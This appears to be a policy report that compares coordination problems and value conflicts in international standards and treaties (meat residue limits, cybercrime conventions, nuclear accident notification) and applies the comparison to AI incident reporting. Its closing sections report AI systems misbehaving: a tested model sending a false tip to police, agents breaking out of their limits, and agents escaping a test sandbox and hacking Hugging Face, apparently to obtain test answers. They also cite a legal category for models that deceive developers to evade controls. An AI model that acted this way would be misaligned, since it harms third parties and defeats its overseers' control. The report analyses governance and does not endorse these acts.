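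In Rome, Ghana asked for a vote and the European Union asked for a secret ballot. The Commission agreed to the secret ballot by 92 votes to 41, decided to hold a vote on adoption by 68 to 64, and adopted the limits by 69 to 67. The EU and eight other countries recorded reservations, and the EU announced that it would not change its law. China and Russia also refused to accept the limits. Smythe notes that the EU and China together consumed about 70 per cent of the world's pork, so adopting the limits did little for exporters.

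Codex had already split over growth hormones in beef, adopting standards for them in 1995 by 33 votes to 29, with 7 abstentions. The EU kept its ban on hormone-treated beef. The United States and Canada won a case against the ban at the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 1998, and from 1999 the United States imposed tariffs on about 117 million dollars of European goods a year. The EU did not lift the ban, and in 2009 it settled with the United States by opening a quota for beef raised without hormones. It still bans both the hormones and ractopamine as growth promoters.

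The underlying argument was about which reasons should count. In 1995 Codex resolved to base its standards on science while also having regard, "where appropriate, to other legitimate factors" that bear on consumers' health and fair trade. Members have since disagreed about what those words cover. USDA attributed the opposition to ractopamine mainly to "non-scientific issues related to consumer concerns". Opponents of a limit for rBST, a hormone that makes cows give more milk, raised animal welfare and the risk of antibiotic resistance. The United States and its allies replied that these matters lay outside Codex's mandate. The rBST limit had waited at the final step since the 1990s, and in 2012 the Commission sent it back to the scientists. Codex also worked on labels for genetically modified food from 1991 until 2011 and finished with guidelines that let each country choose its own approach.

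This outcome fits a value conflict. Governments shared a vocabulary, including an agreed phrase about legitimate factors, but kept different rules, and the American tariffs did not change that. The EU's ban also applies to its own farmers, which is some evidence that it was not only protectionism. But Europe had an economic motive too, because it had milk surpluses and little use for a drug that produced more milk. Urpelainen adds that in the hormone dispute each side feared the precedent. The EU was defending its right to regulate, and the United States worried that other markets, such as Japan, would follow Europe if it won.

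Brazil had approved ractopamine and had no principled objection to it, but then banned the drug to keep its export markets. This matches the model's asymmetric case, in which the country with weak convictions gives way. Canada supported the rBST standard although it had refused to approve the drug for its own cows, so a government's vote for a standard is weak evidence that it will follow that standard at home.

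The Codex Alimentarius Commission prized consensus but still voted on ractopamine, which Burkard (2012), in *The Ractopamine Dispute in the Codex Alimentarius Commission*, blames on the link to the WTO. Before 1995 Codex standards were closer to advice. Afterwards a country with a stricter rule could face a trade dispute over it, so both sides had more reason to fight over the text. Fearon's model of bargaining predicts this, since states hold out for longer when they expect to be bound by the result. Giving a standards body more force can therefore make agreement harder on the issues where members disagree most.

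### Choosing among acceptable rules

The history of financial regulation is less clear-cut. Officials from different countries meet in informal networks, such as the Basel Committee for banks and IOSCO for securities markets, and write non-binding norms. After the 2008 financial crisis, the legal scholars Chris Brummer and Pierre-Hugues Verdier argued that such networks work only where interests already coincide. Verdier considered them suited to little besides "uncontroversial technical solutions".

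Ahdieh (2015), in *Coordination and Conflict*, answers that they have misread the game theory. He uses an old example of a simple distributional conflict, in which a couple want to spend the evening together but disagree about where. Once they are out together, neither will leave. Uncertainty about what the other will do keeps them apart, and regulators can reduce that kind of uncertainty by meeting often, exchanging information and watching which way other members lean. A network also helps the loser save face. Ahdieh cites Amir Licht's point that a small country's regulator may find it more respectable to yield to IOSCO than to the American securities regulator.

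His main example is accounting. The American regulator resisted the international accounting standards for years, then became more receptive as they looked likely to dominate. Since 2007 the United States has accepted foreign companies' accounts prepared under the international standards, but American companies still report under American rules, so the country works with both.

Ahdieh's argument holds as long as each party gains more from matching the others than it loses by switching, so the conflict in his title is over how the benefits are divided. He is less convincing about offshore financial centres, which Brummer argues attract business with lax rules. Ahdieh replies that even these centres want to belong to world markets, but French television makers wanted that too and still preferred a standard that kept rivals out. Ahdieh also concedes that networks may be poor at enforcement,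 and Verdier blames poor enforcement for the failings of the first Basel accord on bank capital. Ahdieh's case is theoretical, with brief illustrations, so it shows that networks can help in a conflict but not how often they do.

A shared wish for a common rule does not explain which rule states adopt. Stephen Krasner took up that question in *Global Communications and National Power* (1991), which covers broadcasting, satellite imaging, the radio spectrum and telecommunications. He pointed out that there are usually many arrangements in which no state can do better without another doing worse, and that states fight over which to have. Power can decide who takes part, who moves first, and how much a state loses by refusing. In telecommunications and the radio spectrum, states needed to coordinate, so they made common rules, which changed as power and technology changed. Where states disagreed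 about basic principles, as they did over radio broadcasts into other countries and satellite images of foreign territory, no common regime emerged and powerful states did as they chose.

Krasner's distinction is close to the one in this report, and he found it in a field most people would call technical. The history of colour television only partly supports him. Power and alliances explain much of which countries backed which system, since SECAM's supporters were mostly the Soviet Union, Eastern Europe and former French colonies. But they explain why three systems survived only in the sense that no government was strong enough to impose one.

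Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal sorted standards in more detail in *International 'Standards' and International Governance* (2001), according to the kind of side effect each one deals with. Some deal with network effects, where a product becomes more useful as more people use a compatible one. These resemble coordination games, and private or technical bodies can often handle them. Others deal with physical harm that crosses borders, such as pollution. These resemble the Prisoner's Dilemma, and governments usually have to enforce them. E2B belongs in the first group. Ractopamine fits neither, because an importing country can stop the meat at the border and the members disagree about which reasons should count. Like Stein's scheme, the typology has no natural place for a value conflict.

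### When a contested choice is presented as technical

In 1965, Leslie Hayes, the interim director of the International Radio Consultative Committee, told the Vienna meeting that the committee's recommendations must rest on technical considerations as long as it was "a technical organization". Many of the delegations were led by politicians and included companies that owned the patents. Critics of standards bodies complain that such language lets a committee of engineers settle a political question before outsiders notice it.

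Value conflicts have also arisen over AI standards. In December 2019 the *Financial Times* reported, from leaked documents, that Chinese companies including ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were proposing facial recognition and surveillance standards at the ITU. The drafts described uses such as police checks on people in public places, and one listed race among the features a database should record. The newspaper also reported that many governments in Africa, the Middle East and Asia adopt ITU standards as policy. The EU's AI Act relies on standards bodies to spell out what many of its duties mean in practice. In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), the legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius objected that this hands value-laden choices to private organisations in which consumer and civil rights groups have little say. An engineer who writes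 an accuracy standard may have to decide how much worse a system can perform for one ethnic group than for another, which cannot be determined by measurement.

At Codex, calling a matter technical and leaving it to science alone also excluded animal welfare from the decision, because Codex's scientists assess only risks to human health.

Defenders can fairly reply that standards are mostly voluntary and that the contested choices in these histories did not go unnoticed. France and West Germany knew what was at stake in Oslo, and the EU saw the ractopamine limit coming for years and rejected it. Ahdieh argues that pointing to strong states' power in networks is "no critique at all", because strong states exercise power in every forum. Treating every committee as a political arena can also block useful agreements. Drug regulators might never have finished a common dictionary if every field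 had led to an argument about sovereignty.

The reply works well for governments that have the resources to follow the committees' work. West Germany sent 43 delegates to Oslo and Senegal sent one. Smythe reports that many Codex working groups operate only in English and that industry representatives often sit in national delegations. She also argues that the threat of a trade dispute gives smaller countries a strong incentive to adopt Codex standards. A government in that position can find a formally voluntary standard hard to refuse, and may have had no delegate present when the committee decided on it.

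Sorting a draft by layers would at least make such choices visible. In a facial recognition standard, details such as image resolution and file format are coordination problems, like choosing a date format. The lists of personal features to record and of approved uses involve value conflicts. A committee could let engineers settle the technical details and send the two lists to governments, which would then have to vote in their own names on whether to record race.

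## What does treaty history show?

The drafters of the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime also had to deal with both technical provisions and a dispute about principle, and they put the two in separate texts. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened the convention for signature in November 2001. Countries that join must criminalise hacking, computer fraud and similar acts, and must help one another's police collect electronic evidence. Some delegations also wanted a ban on racist material online. Others objected on free-speech grounds, so the drafters put the ban in a separate protocol, which opened for signature in January 2003. A government can join the convention without the protocol. Few cases in the treaty record come closer to an experiment, because the same organisation offered much the same countries two texts, fourteen months apart,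 and only one contained the disputed ban.

### A treaty and its protocol

The United States' objection to the hate-speech protocol was on record before the protocol was finished. The First Amendment protects most racist speech. In 2001 a federal court in California considered a French order that the internet company Yahoo! block access in France to Nazi material on its site. The court declared the order a "real and immediate" threat to the company's First Amendment rights, according to *Hate-Speech Protocol to Cybercrime Convention* (2002), a note on American legal practice. (An appeals court dismissed the case in 2006 without deciding the free-speech question.) In December 2001 two senior Justice Department officials wrote to the committee drafting the protocol. Once the committee had finished, the United States announced that it would not join because it considered the protocol inconsistent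 with its constitution. An analyst in 2001 could have correctly predicted that the ban would be a value conflict for the United States.

Thirty countries signed the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime on its first day. The Council of Europe's web page *The Convention on Cybercrime (Budapest Convention, ETS No. 185) and its Protocols* now lists 84 parties to the convention. Its page *First Additional Protocol to the Convention on Cybercrime* lists 38 parties to that protocol. All 38 are also parties to the convention.

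| | Convention | Protocol on racist material |
|---|---|---|
| Opened for signature | November 2001 | January 2003 |
| Months until it took effect | 31 | 37 |
| Parties now | 84 | 38 |
| of which Council of Europe members | 45 | 33 |
| of which other countries | 39 | 5 |

The convention and the protocol took effect at a similar pace because each needed only five ratifications. The gap in membership opened later. About three-quarters of the European parties to the convention also accepted the protocol, but only five of the 39 parties from outside the organisation did: Benin, Morocco, Paraguay, Rwanda and Senegal. The United States, Japan, Australia and the United Kingdom are parties to the convention but not the protocol.

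Not all of the 46 countries that joined only the convention stayed out of the protocol because of a value conflict. Austria and Belgium, for example, have not ratified the protocol, though both punish Holocaust denial under their own laws. The protocol also lets a country exempt itself from parts of the ban where its free-speech principles require it, so some governments with doubts could have joined on those terms. Many probably saw little to gain, because the convention already gives police a network of foreign colleagues to call in an emergency, and the protocol adds only one more kind of crime they can call about. The protocol's low membership therefore reflects a small g in some countries and a large d in others, but evidence from the time shows which applied in only a few cases, such as the United States.

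The drafters did keep one ban on content in the main text, the ban on child sexual abuse material. Governments agreed on that ban, so their disagreement over the other one did not come from a general unwillingness to regulate content. They still disagreed about realistic images in which no real child appears. The convention's definition covers these images, but countries may opt out of that part. In April 2002 the US Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on such images, and when the United States ratified the convention in 2006, it accepted that part only as far as its constitution allows. Sexual images made with AI have since reopened the question of whether to ban images that show no real child.

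Russia, China and India have not joined, even after the drafters split the text. Russia, which belonged to the Council of Europe until 2022, objected to a provision that lets police obtain data stored in another country with the consent of someone entitled to disclose it, without asking that country's government. The dispute was over sovereignty, and the drafters left the provision in the main text. Russia went on to campaign for a United Nations treaty instead, and its 2021 draft included extremism offences. The General Assembly adopted a convention in December 2024 that left those offences out and kept a ban on child sexual abuse material. The second negotiation had a different sponsor and involved many more governments, but it included and excluded nearly the same kinds of content.

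### Chernobyl and Dubai

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government told other countries nothing until 28 April, after radiation alarms had gone off at the Forsmark power station in Sweden and Swedish officials had begun asking questions. In May the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, proposed an international warning system. Government experts drafted a treaty in Vienna in about four weeks that summer. The member states of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted it on 26 September, and the Soviet Union and the United States both signed it at once.

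The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident requires a country to warn any state that an accident may physically affect. The country must do this "forthwith", directly or through the IAEA, and give the time, place and nature of the accident. It must then pass on what it knows about the cause, the material released, the weather and the measures it is taking to protect people.

No state had a stake in this treaty's list of data to report, and the choice of the IAEA to receive the data caused little trouble. The threshold for reporting was more sensitive. A country must report an accident only if radioactive material has crossed or may cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance" for another state. The treaty gives no figure for this, and the country that had the accident judges first whether it meets the test. Accidents with nuclear weapons are exempt, though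 the five recognised nuclear powers said they would report them voluntarily. The treaty provides for no inspectors or penalties. If enforcement is a problem, the text should be vague where states would gain from cheating, and here the vague part is the threshold.

Governments have since reported some events but not others. Japan informed the IAEA about the Fukushima Daiichi plant on 11 March 2011, the day the tsunami struck. Three weeks later the plant's operator released thousands of tonnes of slightly radioactive water into the sea, and South Korea complained that it had received no warning. In the autumn of 2017 monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive by-product of nuclear fuel, at levels too low to harm people there. The IAEA asked its members for information, but none reported a release that could explain it. Within weeks German and French radiation authorities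 pointed to the southern Urals or the region between the Volga and the Urals. In 2019 a large group of scientists confirmed this and named the Mayak reprocessing plant as the most probable source, but Russia denied that the plant was responsible.

In Fearon's model, a state keeps an agreement if others would notice cheating soon enough. Nuclear accidents are unusually hard to hide because wind carries radioactive material abroad, and Fukushima was also shown on television. But detecting a release doesn't guarantee an admission. In the ruthenium case, other countries knew within days that there had been a release and within weeks roughly where it came from, yet no state has admitted responsibility. Violations of a treaty on AI incidents would be harder to detect, because most such incidents leave no trace abroad.

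The second case, which went badly, was a conference the ITU held in Dubai in December 2012 to revise the International Telecommunication Regulations, a 1988 treaty on how countries connect their telephone networks and settle the bills. Much of the agenda was routine. Delegates agreed, for example, that travellers should get clear information about roaming prices and local emergency numbers. Russia, with support from China, Saudi Arabia and others, then proposed that all governments have equal rights to manage the internet, including its names and addresses, which a non-profit body in California managed under a contract with the American government. The sponsors withdrew the proposal within days, but the final package still included an article on unwanted bulk messages, an article on network security and a non-binding resolution on the ITU's role in internet matters.

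The negotiators added a sentence saying that the regulations did not deal with the content of messages. This did not satisfy the United States, which argued that a government cannot act against spam without looking at content. Eighty-nine countries signed, and 55 of those entitled to sign did not, including the United States, Japan, Australia and all of the European Union. Since 2015 the new version has applied among the countries that accepted it, while the others have kept the 1988 version.

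Brazil, Mexico, South Africa and South Korea signed, so the split was not simply between democracies and autocracies. The American government believed that private bodies should run the internet, and the private body in question was American. Switching sides would have meant giving up both a principle and a good deal of power, and an analyst would have no way to weigh the two separately. The disagreement lasted partly because little depended on settling it, since international traffic ran mostly on commercial contracts between operators, which continued as before.

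The internet resolution at Dubai was already a separate, non-binding text. The separation did not help because one signature covered the whole package, so a government that wanted clearer roaming prices also had to sign the resolution. At Budapest, each text had its own signature, and the United States could join the convention without joining the protocol. The comparison rests on two cases, and the dispute in Dubai was also larger, but it suggests that separate signatures matter more than separate documents.

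### What the UN's treaty collection contains

Cases like these are memorable because something dramatic happened, so they may be poor guides to treaties in general. Koremenos's random sample best guards against that problem. She took agreements from the United Nations Treaty Series, where governments register them, under headings covering monetary matters, investment, finance, farm commodities, the environment, human rights, security and disarmament. She put these agreements in random order and checked each one against fixed criteria. Koremenos and students trained in the theory then used each agreement's goals and the history between the parties to judge which problems it was meant to solve.

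Koremenos studied 145 agreements in 2009. Enforcement and distribution problems each appeared in just over a quarter of them. The most common problem, present in 66 per cent, was what she calls uncertainty about the state of the world, meaning that governments do not know what they will gain or lose from an agreement. When Denmark and Sweden agreed in 1974 to limit pollution in the Sound between them, neither knew how much waste the water already held or how much it could take.

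The paper gave no figure for coordination. Koremenos later enlarged the sample to 234 agreements, which became the basis of a book in 2016. Koremenos and Hong (2012), in *Explaining Away the Human Rights Dummy*, reported the results for that larger sample:

| Problem | Economics | Environment | Human rights | Security | All 234 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the state of the world | 78% | 67% | 27% | 45% | 60% |
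| Enforcement | 37% | 40% | 27% | 26% | 33% |
| Distribution | 18% | 19% | 56% | 26% | 27% |
| Coordination | 30% | 14% | 5% | 45% | 26% |

One agreement can have several problems, so the columns do not add up to 100. The judgements are also inexact, and an article Koremenos published a year later put enforcement problems at 30 per cent.

The quarter of treaties in the last row address coordination problems in Koremenos's sense, which differs from pure coordination. For her, a coordination problem exists when the parties must hit exactly one outcome to be better off at all, so that even a slightly different outcome does serious damage. Her example is New START, the 2010 nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia. If it had required both sides only to "reduce" their weapons, the side that cut more would have ended up worse off than with no treaty. A treaty against child labour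 doesn't have this problem, because if one country protects everyone under 18 and another only those under 15, both still prefer the treaty to nothing.

This definition depends on how quickly the gain from matching disappears as two rules drift apart, regardless of whether the parties care which rule they share. It puts arms control in the same class as date formats, although Stein would treat arms control as a standard case for inspection. Agreements with a coordination problem but no distribution problem come closer to pure coordination, and they make up 15 per cent of the sample. They include treaties on fighting forest fires across a border and on not taxing the same income twice. But security agreements are heavily over-represented among them, and some of those give the parties a reason to cheat, so the true share of pure coordination in the sample is probably well under 15 per cent.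 Another 11 per cent of agreements have both problems, and 16 per cent have only a distribution problem. The remaining 58 per cent have neither, such as Germany's agreements to send plant scientists to developing countries.

Value conflicts are easiest to see in human rights agreements, although Koremenos and Hong classify them as distribution problems. They describe two states drafting a treaty on women's rights, one with a stronger domestic rule than the other. Each would rather have no treaty than change its own rule. In the two-number model, d is larger than g for both, so a precise common rule is impossible. But both also want to raise standards in third countries, and they can do that with language loose enough to cover both rules. The sample fits this account. Coders judged 39 per cent of human rights agreements vague to some degree, against 2 per cent of economic ones. By the time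 the agreements took effect, governments had also attached reservations, which are formal exemptions from particular provisions, to 32 per cent of human rights agreements, against 1 per cent of economic ones.

The American Convention on Human Rights used vague wording to accommodate disagreement over abortion. Its article on the right to life protects life "in general, from the moment of conception". Twelve of the 23 members of the Organization of American States allowed abortion in some cases when they negotiated the treaty, and the words "in general" let all 23 accept the text. The countries share a rule on paper but did not have to change their practice, so this counts as shared vocabulary under the three-step measure of convergence. The Convention on the Rights of the Child accommodated disagreement over adoption through exemptions instead. Fifteen states exempted themselves from the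 adoption clause, several because Islamic family law does not recognise adoption in the Western sense, and remained bound by the rest of the treaty.

Koremenos also makes an argument about technical standards that bears directly on AI. In *(Re)discovering the continent* (2016), the opening chapter of her book, she reasons that states will probably disagree over which standard to choose, but that none will have an incentive to defect once they have chosen. She therefore expects treaties to provide for punishment where there is an enforcement problem, but not where states only disagree over terms. Her claim about standards is an illustration and not a finding, because the headings from which she drew her sample exclude telecommunications and industrial standards. The histories of standards bodies mostly support it. Nobody secretly cheated on the PAL television standard, and although drug regulators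 added their own fields to the common report, they did so openly.

Koremenos (2012), in *What's Left Out and Why?*, tested the part about punishment and found formal punishment clauses in 77 of the 234 agreements. Other things being equal, an enforcement problem raised the chance of such a clause by about 30 percentage points. A commitment problem, where a government fears that its successors will go back on the deal, raised it by 42 points. A simple model using these and a few other features, such as whether the treaty had only two parties, classified 85 per cent of the agreements correctly. Always guessing "no clause" would have been right 67 per cent of the time. The kind of problem therefore predicts how governments write a treaty, which is good evidence that labels like these describe something real.

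There are two reasons to be cautious about these results. First, the model predicted a punishment clause in fourteen agreements that lack one, half of which concern human rights. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has no such clause either, although the temptation to cheat on it is severe. Koremenos suggests that governments sometimes leave punishment informal on purpose. She may be right, but a missing clause can't support the theory without separate evidence of informal punishment, and she proposes detailed case studies to look for it. Second, the coders inferred each problem from a treaty that already existed. Koremenos used one group of people to judge the problems and another to record the clauses, which prevents the crudest bias, but both groups studied only negotiations that had succeeded.

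Deciding what counts as a temptation to cheat also takes judgement. According to *Coding rules* (2016), an appendix to the same book, coders asked whether one state would want to break the agreement if another did. For arms control, the answer is usually yes. But if a country abolished women's right to vote, its treaty partners would gain nothing by doing the same, so the coders did not count an enforcement problem there. Governments still often break such treaties, but for domestic reasons.

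The two-number model leaves out uncertainty, the most common problem in the table, because it assumes that each government knows its own g and d. Suppose that matching is worth 3 a year to a country, and that the yearly cost of the common rule will turn out to be either 1 or 5, with equal chances. A permanent treaty is worth nothing on average, because the country gains 2 a year in one case and loses 2 in the other. If the treaty runs for one year and the country can then leave, the first year is still worth nothing on average, but every later year is worth 1 on average, since the country stays only if the cost proved low. Governments seem to reason this way, as more than 80 per cent of the economic agreements in the sample have an end date. A country may therefore refuse a permanent rule on a new technology because it does not yet know what the rule will cost, even if it does not object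 to the rule itself.

### Whether treaties change anything

Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, collected 224 statistical studies of treaties' effects, converted the results of the 82 better ones to a common scale and pooled them by subject. Treaties on trade and finance consistently produced their intended effects, but those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, the sea and security did not.

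Some of the results cast doubt on using treaties to change conduct. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, reports that the Convention on the Rights of the Child had the most harmful associations of any treaty studied, including increases in child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic credit and face few consequences for ignoring them. Membership of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the forerunner of the WTO, was associated with large reductions in child labour, although that treaty was about tariffs.

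Outside trade and finance, enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, were the only feature negotiators can choose that was associated with better results. Arrangements for complaints, oversight or transparency made no measurable difference. This casts doubt on the idea that inspection alone can solve an enforcement problem. In Fearon's formula, early detection works because the injured state then stops cooperating, which harms the cheat. A transparency clause does nothing if nobody acts on what it reveals. Poirier told the magazine Nautilus that trade treaties worked with or without a formal enforcement mechanism. A plausible reason is that a country hurt by a broken trade promise can raise its own tariffs and hurt the other side's exporters, whether or not a treaty provides for it.

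Treaties negotiated by small groups also seemed to work better than those negotiated by large ones. Poirier and Hoffman think that large groups working by consensus may weaken the text until everyone can accept it, and call the evidence suggestive. Researchers also found larger effects when they measured from signing than from ratification or entry into force. The authors conclude that negotiating and signing may change behaviour more than the legal obligation does. Another explanation is that governments sign when they have already decided to change.

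The same doubt applies to the good result for trade. *Do We Really Know the WTO Cures Cancer?* (Chaudoin, Hays and Hicks 2016) replicated 94 statistical models from 16 published studies and tested whether WTO membership appeared to affect outcomes that have little or no theoretical connection to it. Membership had a "significant" effect on 34 per cent of them. Countries that join the WTO differ from those that do not in ways the models miss, so the effects of those differences are mistaken for effects of the treaty. The rate of false results was similarly high for a treaty on trade in endangered species, so the problem is not specific to the WTO. This is a reason to trust any single estimate less, but it does not explain why studies using similar methods found good results only for trade and finance.

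For sorting AI rules, the larger limitation is what these studies measure. Hoffman and colleagues look at whether a treaty improved health, rights or the environment, but a coordination treaty succeeds if countries use the same form. A common tax form that saves two finance ministries a month of correspondence might be a complete success without affecting any outcome a researcher would study. The review also excludes treaties between only two countries, which leaves out most agreements on double taxation and border fires. It offers little evidence on the Chernobyl convention, because serious nuclear accidents are too rare for statistics and a treaty needed on only a few days will show no effect the rest of the time.

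### The negotiations that left no treaty

Both bodies of evidence cover only the treaties that governments concluded, so on their own they cannot show how often value conflicts prevent agreement. Suppose governments face 1,000 issues, half of them value conflicts, and conclude treaties on 90 per cent of the other issues but only 1 per cent of the value conflicts. Of the resulting 455 treaties, 5, or about 1 per cent, will concern value conflicts. Now suppose only 10 of the 1,000 issues are value conflicts and governments conclude treaties on 90 per cent of issues of every kind. Of the resulting 900 treaties, 9, or 1 per cent, will concern value conflicts. The share is about the same even though value conflicts nearly always prevent agreement in the first case and make no difference in the second.

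Koremenos found deadlock in 1 per cent of her first sample, but either world would produce that figure. She has a fair answer to part of the criticism. In *Selection issues in international cooperation data sets* (2016), another appendix to her book, she argues that critics sometimes overstate the bias because they misunderstand the question being asked. Existing agreements are the right ones to study for questions about how governments design the agreements they make, and her finding about punishment clauses answers a question of this kind. But her data cannot show whether a coordination problem is more likely than a value conflict to end in agreement, because that is a question about issues rather than agreements.

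Treaty negotiations often fail, at least where researchers have counted the failures. *Choosing not to conclude* (Konken, 2021) used press releases, leaked cables and archived government web pages to list every preferential trade agreement that the United States or Canada had tried to negotiate since 1980. It included a negotiation if the governments had announced it and held at least one formal round, and counted it as failed if they had not met for 18 months and gave no sign of meeting in the next 12. By this test, 46 per cent of the negotiations failed, including 42 per cent of the American ones and 50 per cent of the Canadian ones. The failed talks took at least 161 years in total. Earlier research had concluded that democracies are especially willing to sign trade deals with one another. Konken found that the United States and Canada had often sought deals with autocracies too, but that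 those talks were the ones that tended to fail.

Konken's list also omits every idea that officials dropped before governments announced talks, and Konken calls the full set of possible agreements unknowable. The missing ideas probably include those with the worst enforcement problems, as Fearon's argument implies, and those with deep value conflicts. For example, no one has opened negotiations on a joint European and Chinese rule for scoring citizens.

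Treaty collections also miss many of the easiest cases. Stein thought that a convention was enough for a coordination problem, and a convention need not be a treaty. The UN's collection doesn't include the drug regulators' E2B format or the meat standards of Codex, and Koremenos's sample omits informal agreements by design. Because these collections leave out coordination problems that were solved without a treaty, as well as the many value conflicts that never produced one, counting treaties is a poor way to learn how either kind of problem usually turns out.

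Knowing that trade talks failed also isn't enough to tell us why. Konken attributes many of the failures to changes of leadership and to the growing number of trade agreements already in force, which made each new one less necessary. Canada's talks with Thailand ended in 2015 because of a military coup. A few disputes did seem to be about principle, such as whether foreign investors should be able to sue governments before private tribunals.

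## Is incident reporting a coordination problem?

Some parts of incident reporting are a coordination problem. Tan Kiat How, a minister in Singapore, thinks countries can agree on reporting even though they regulate AI differently (Lee, 2026, *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*). But a duty to report involves several decisions, and governments have made much more progress on some than on others.

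*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines nine reporting systems from safety-critical industries and distinguishes such systems by seven features, including who reports to whom, whether harm must already have happened, whether reporters stay anonymous, and what the authority does afterwards. Most of these features fit into the four layers of format, threshold, recipient and consequence. The deadline belongs with the threshold, because together they determine when a company has to report.

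### The form

In January 2023 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) set up an expert group on AI incidents. Its chairs came from the European Commission, two American government bodies and a Slovenian research institute. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) presents the resulting form.

The reporting form began as a list of 88 possible criteria from four sources: the OECD's scheme for classifying AI systems, its portal on product recalls, its monitor of AI incidents in the news, and an independent database of AI harms. The final form has 29 criteria, made up of the 10 that appeared in at least three of the four sources and 19 others that filled gaps. Only seven are compulsory. The person filling in the form must give a title, a description, the way the AI system contributed, their own role, supporting material,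 the type of harm and its severity, on a scale that runs from "hazard" through "incident" to "disaster". The date, the country, the name of the system and the company that made it are optional. National authorities may make more criteria compulsory, much as drug regulators added regional fields to their common report on side effects.

The form depends on two definitions. An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly harms health, the running of critical infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm.

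No government has a principle at stake in the number of severity grades, or in almost any other part of the form. The exception is the definition of harm to rights. It covers violations of human rights and breaches of the "applicable law" that protects fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights, and that law differs between countries. If an AI system scored citizens in a way that the EU's AI Act forbids, a European official could file the case as an incident, but an official in a country that permits such scoring might see nothing to file. Perset and colleagues accept these differences. They want countries to share the form and choose their own responses, and they think the variation in what countries report will be worth studying. The officials and experts they thank come from countries as different as India, Brazil, Japan and Türkiye, but none is from a Chinese institution.

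If the sorting is right, technical staff should settle a matter like this quickly and practice should follow. The staff settled it in about two years, but practice has not followed. The OECD published its definition of an incident in May 2024, yet *Designing Incident Reporting Systems* found no consensus definition in July 2025. The European Commission has written its own template for the most powerful models, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains, and American states use yet another definition. In February 2026 the OECD's Secretary-General, Mathias Cormann, still called the framework "emerging" but counted it among the most important safety infrastructure to build, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*.

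Nobody seems to oppose a common reporting form. The more likely obstacle is that authorities still gain little from using the same one, because it saves work only when they read one another's reports, and so far they rarely do. They may start doing so after each has built its own system, and Perset and colleagues warned that aligning the systems at that point would be costly and inefficient. Urpelainen found the same with notifications of new chemicals.

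### The threshold and the deadline

There is much more disagreement over which events a company must report. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems* found that only the EU and China required reports about general-purpose AI in July 2025. Three American states have since begun requiring them too.

| Rule | What the company must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for the most powerful general-purpose models | "Serious incidents", such as death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights or serious harm to property | Without undue delay |
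| California, SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents", in four categories | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Same definition as California | 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from 2027) | Same definition as California | 72 hours |
| China, interim measures on generative AI | Illegal content that the service produces | No fixed number of days |

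China's measures, which took effect in August 2023, require a provider that discovers illegal content to stop it, correct the model and report to the authorities. Illegal content in China includes incitement to overthrow the socialist system. A European regulator would have no use for a report that a chatbot had criticised the Communist Party, and many Europeans would object to a law that required one. This part of the threshold is a value conflict, which an analyst could have identified from the text of the measures in 2023. China also has general cybersecurity rules, which since November 2025 have given most network operators at most four hours to report a serious breach. Every government wants to protect networks of this kind, and these rules could be largely compatible with European or American ones.

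The American definition is unusual because three legislatures adopted it. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) sets out its four categories. Three require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or a billion dollars of damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

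By the three-step measure of convergence, California, New York and Illinois have shared rule text on the threshold but differ on the deadline. The text is precise but covers very little. Fischer and Presta (2026) compare the reporting rules in *AI Goes Off Script* and conclude that none of the year's incidents in which AI agents broke out of their limits has clearly met the definition.

The differences between the deadlines in the table matter less than they seem to. A company that operates everywhere can satisfy all of them by meeting the shortest, so countries gain little from picking the same number. When the clock starts matters more. In July 2026, a model that Anthropic was testing sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer 2026) reports that the company detected this in late September and told the police in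 early October. A deadline that runs from discovery leaves out the first two months. A company that monitors its agents poorly therefore gets more time to report than one that monitors them well, and the clock never starts for a company that doesn't monitor them at all.

Companies also delay reporting because they want to understand an incident before they describe it. After an OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, the company waited a month to tell the government, and then wrote to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its own investigation. The EU's separate rules for high-risk AI systems address this problem by allowing an incomplete first report, with a full one to follow, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). No government has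 a principled reason to refuse such an arrangement, and other countries could easily copy it.

### One breach under five sets of rules

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI disclosed that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills internally, and one of the models they ran on was unreleased. The agents escaped their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to get the answers to the test. Arnold and Llerena call it the first known autonomous cyber incident by systems not yet available to the public.

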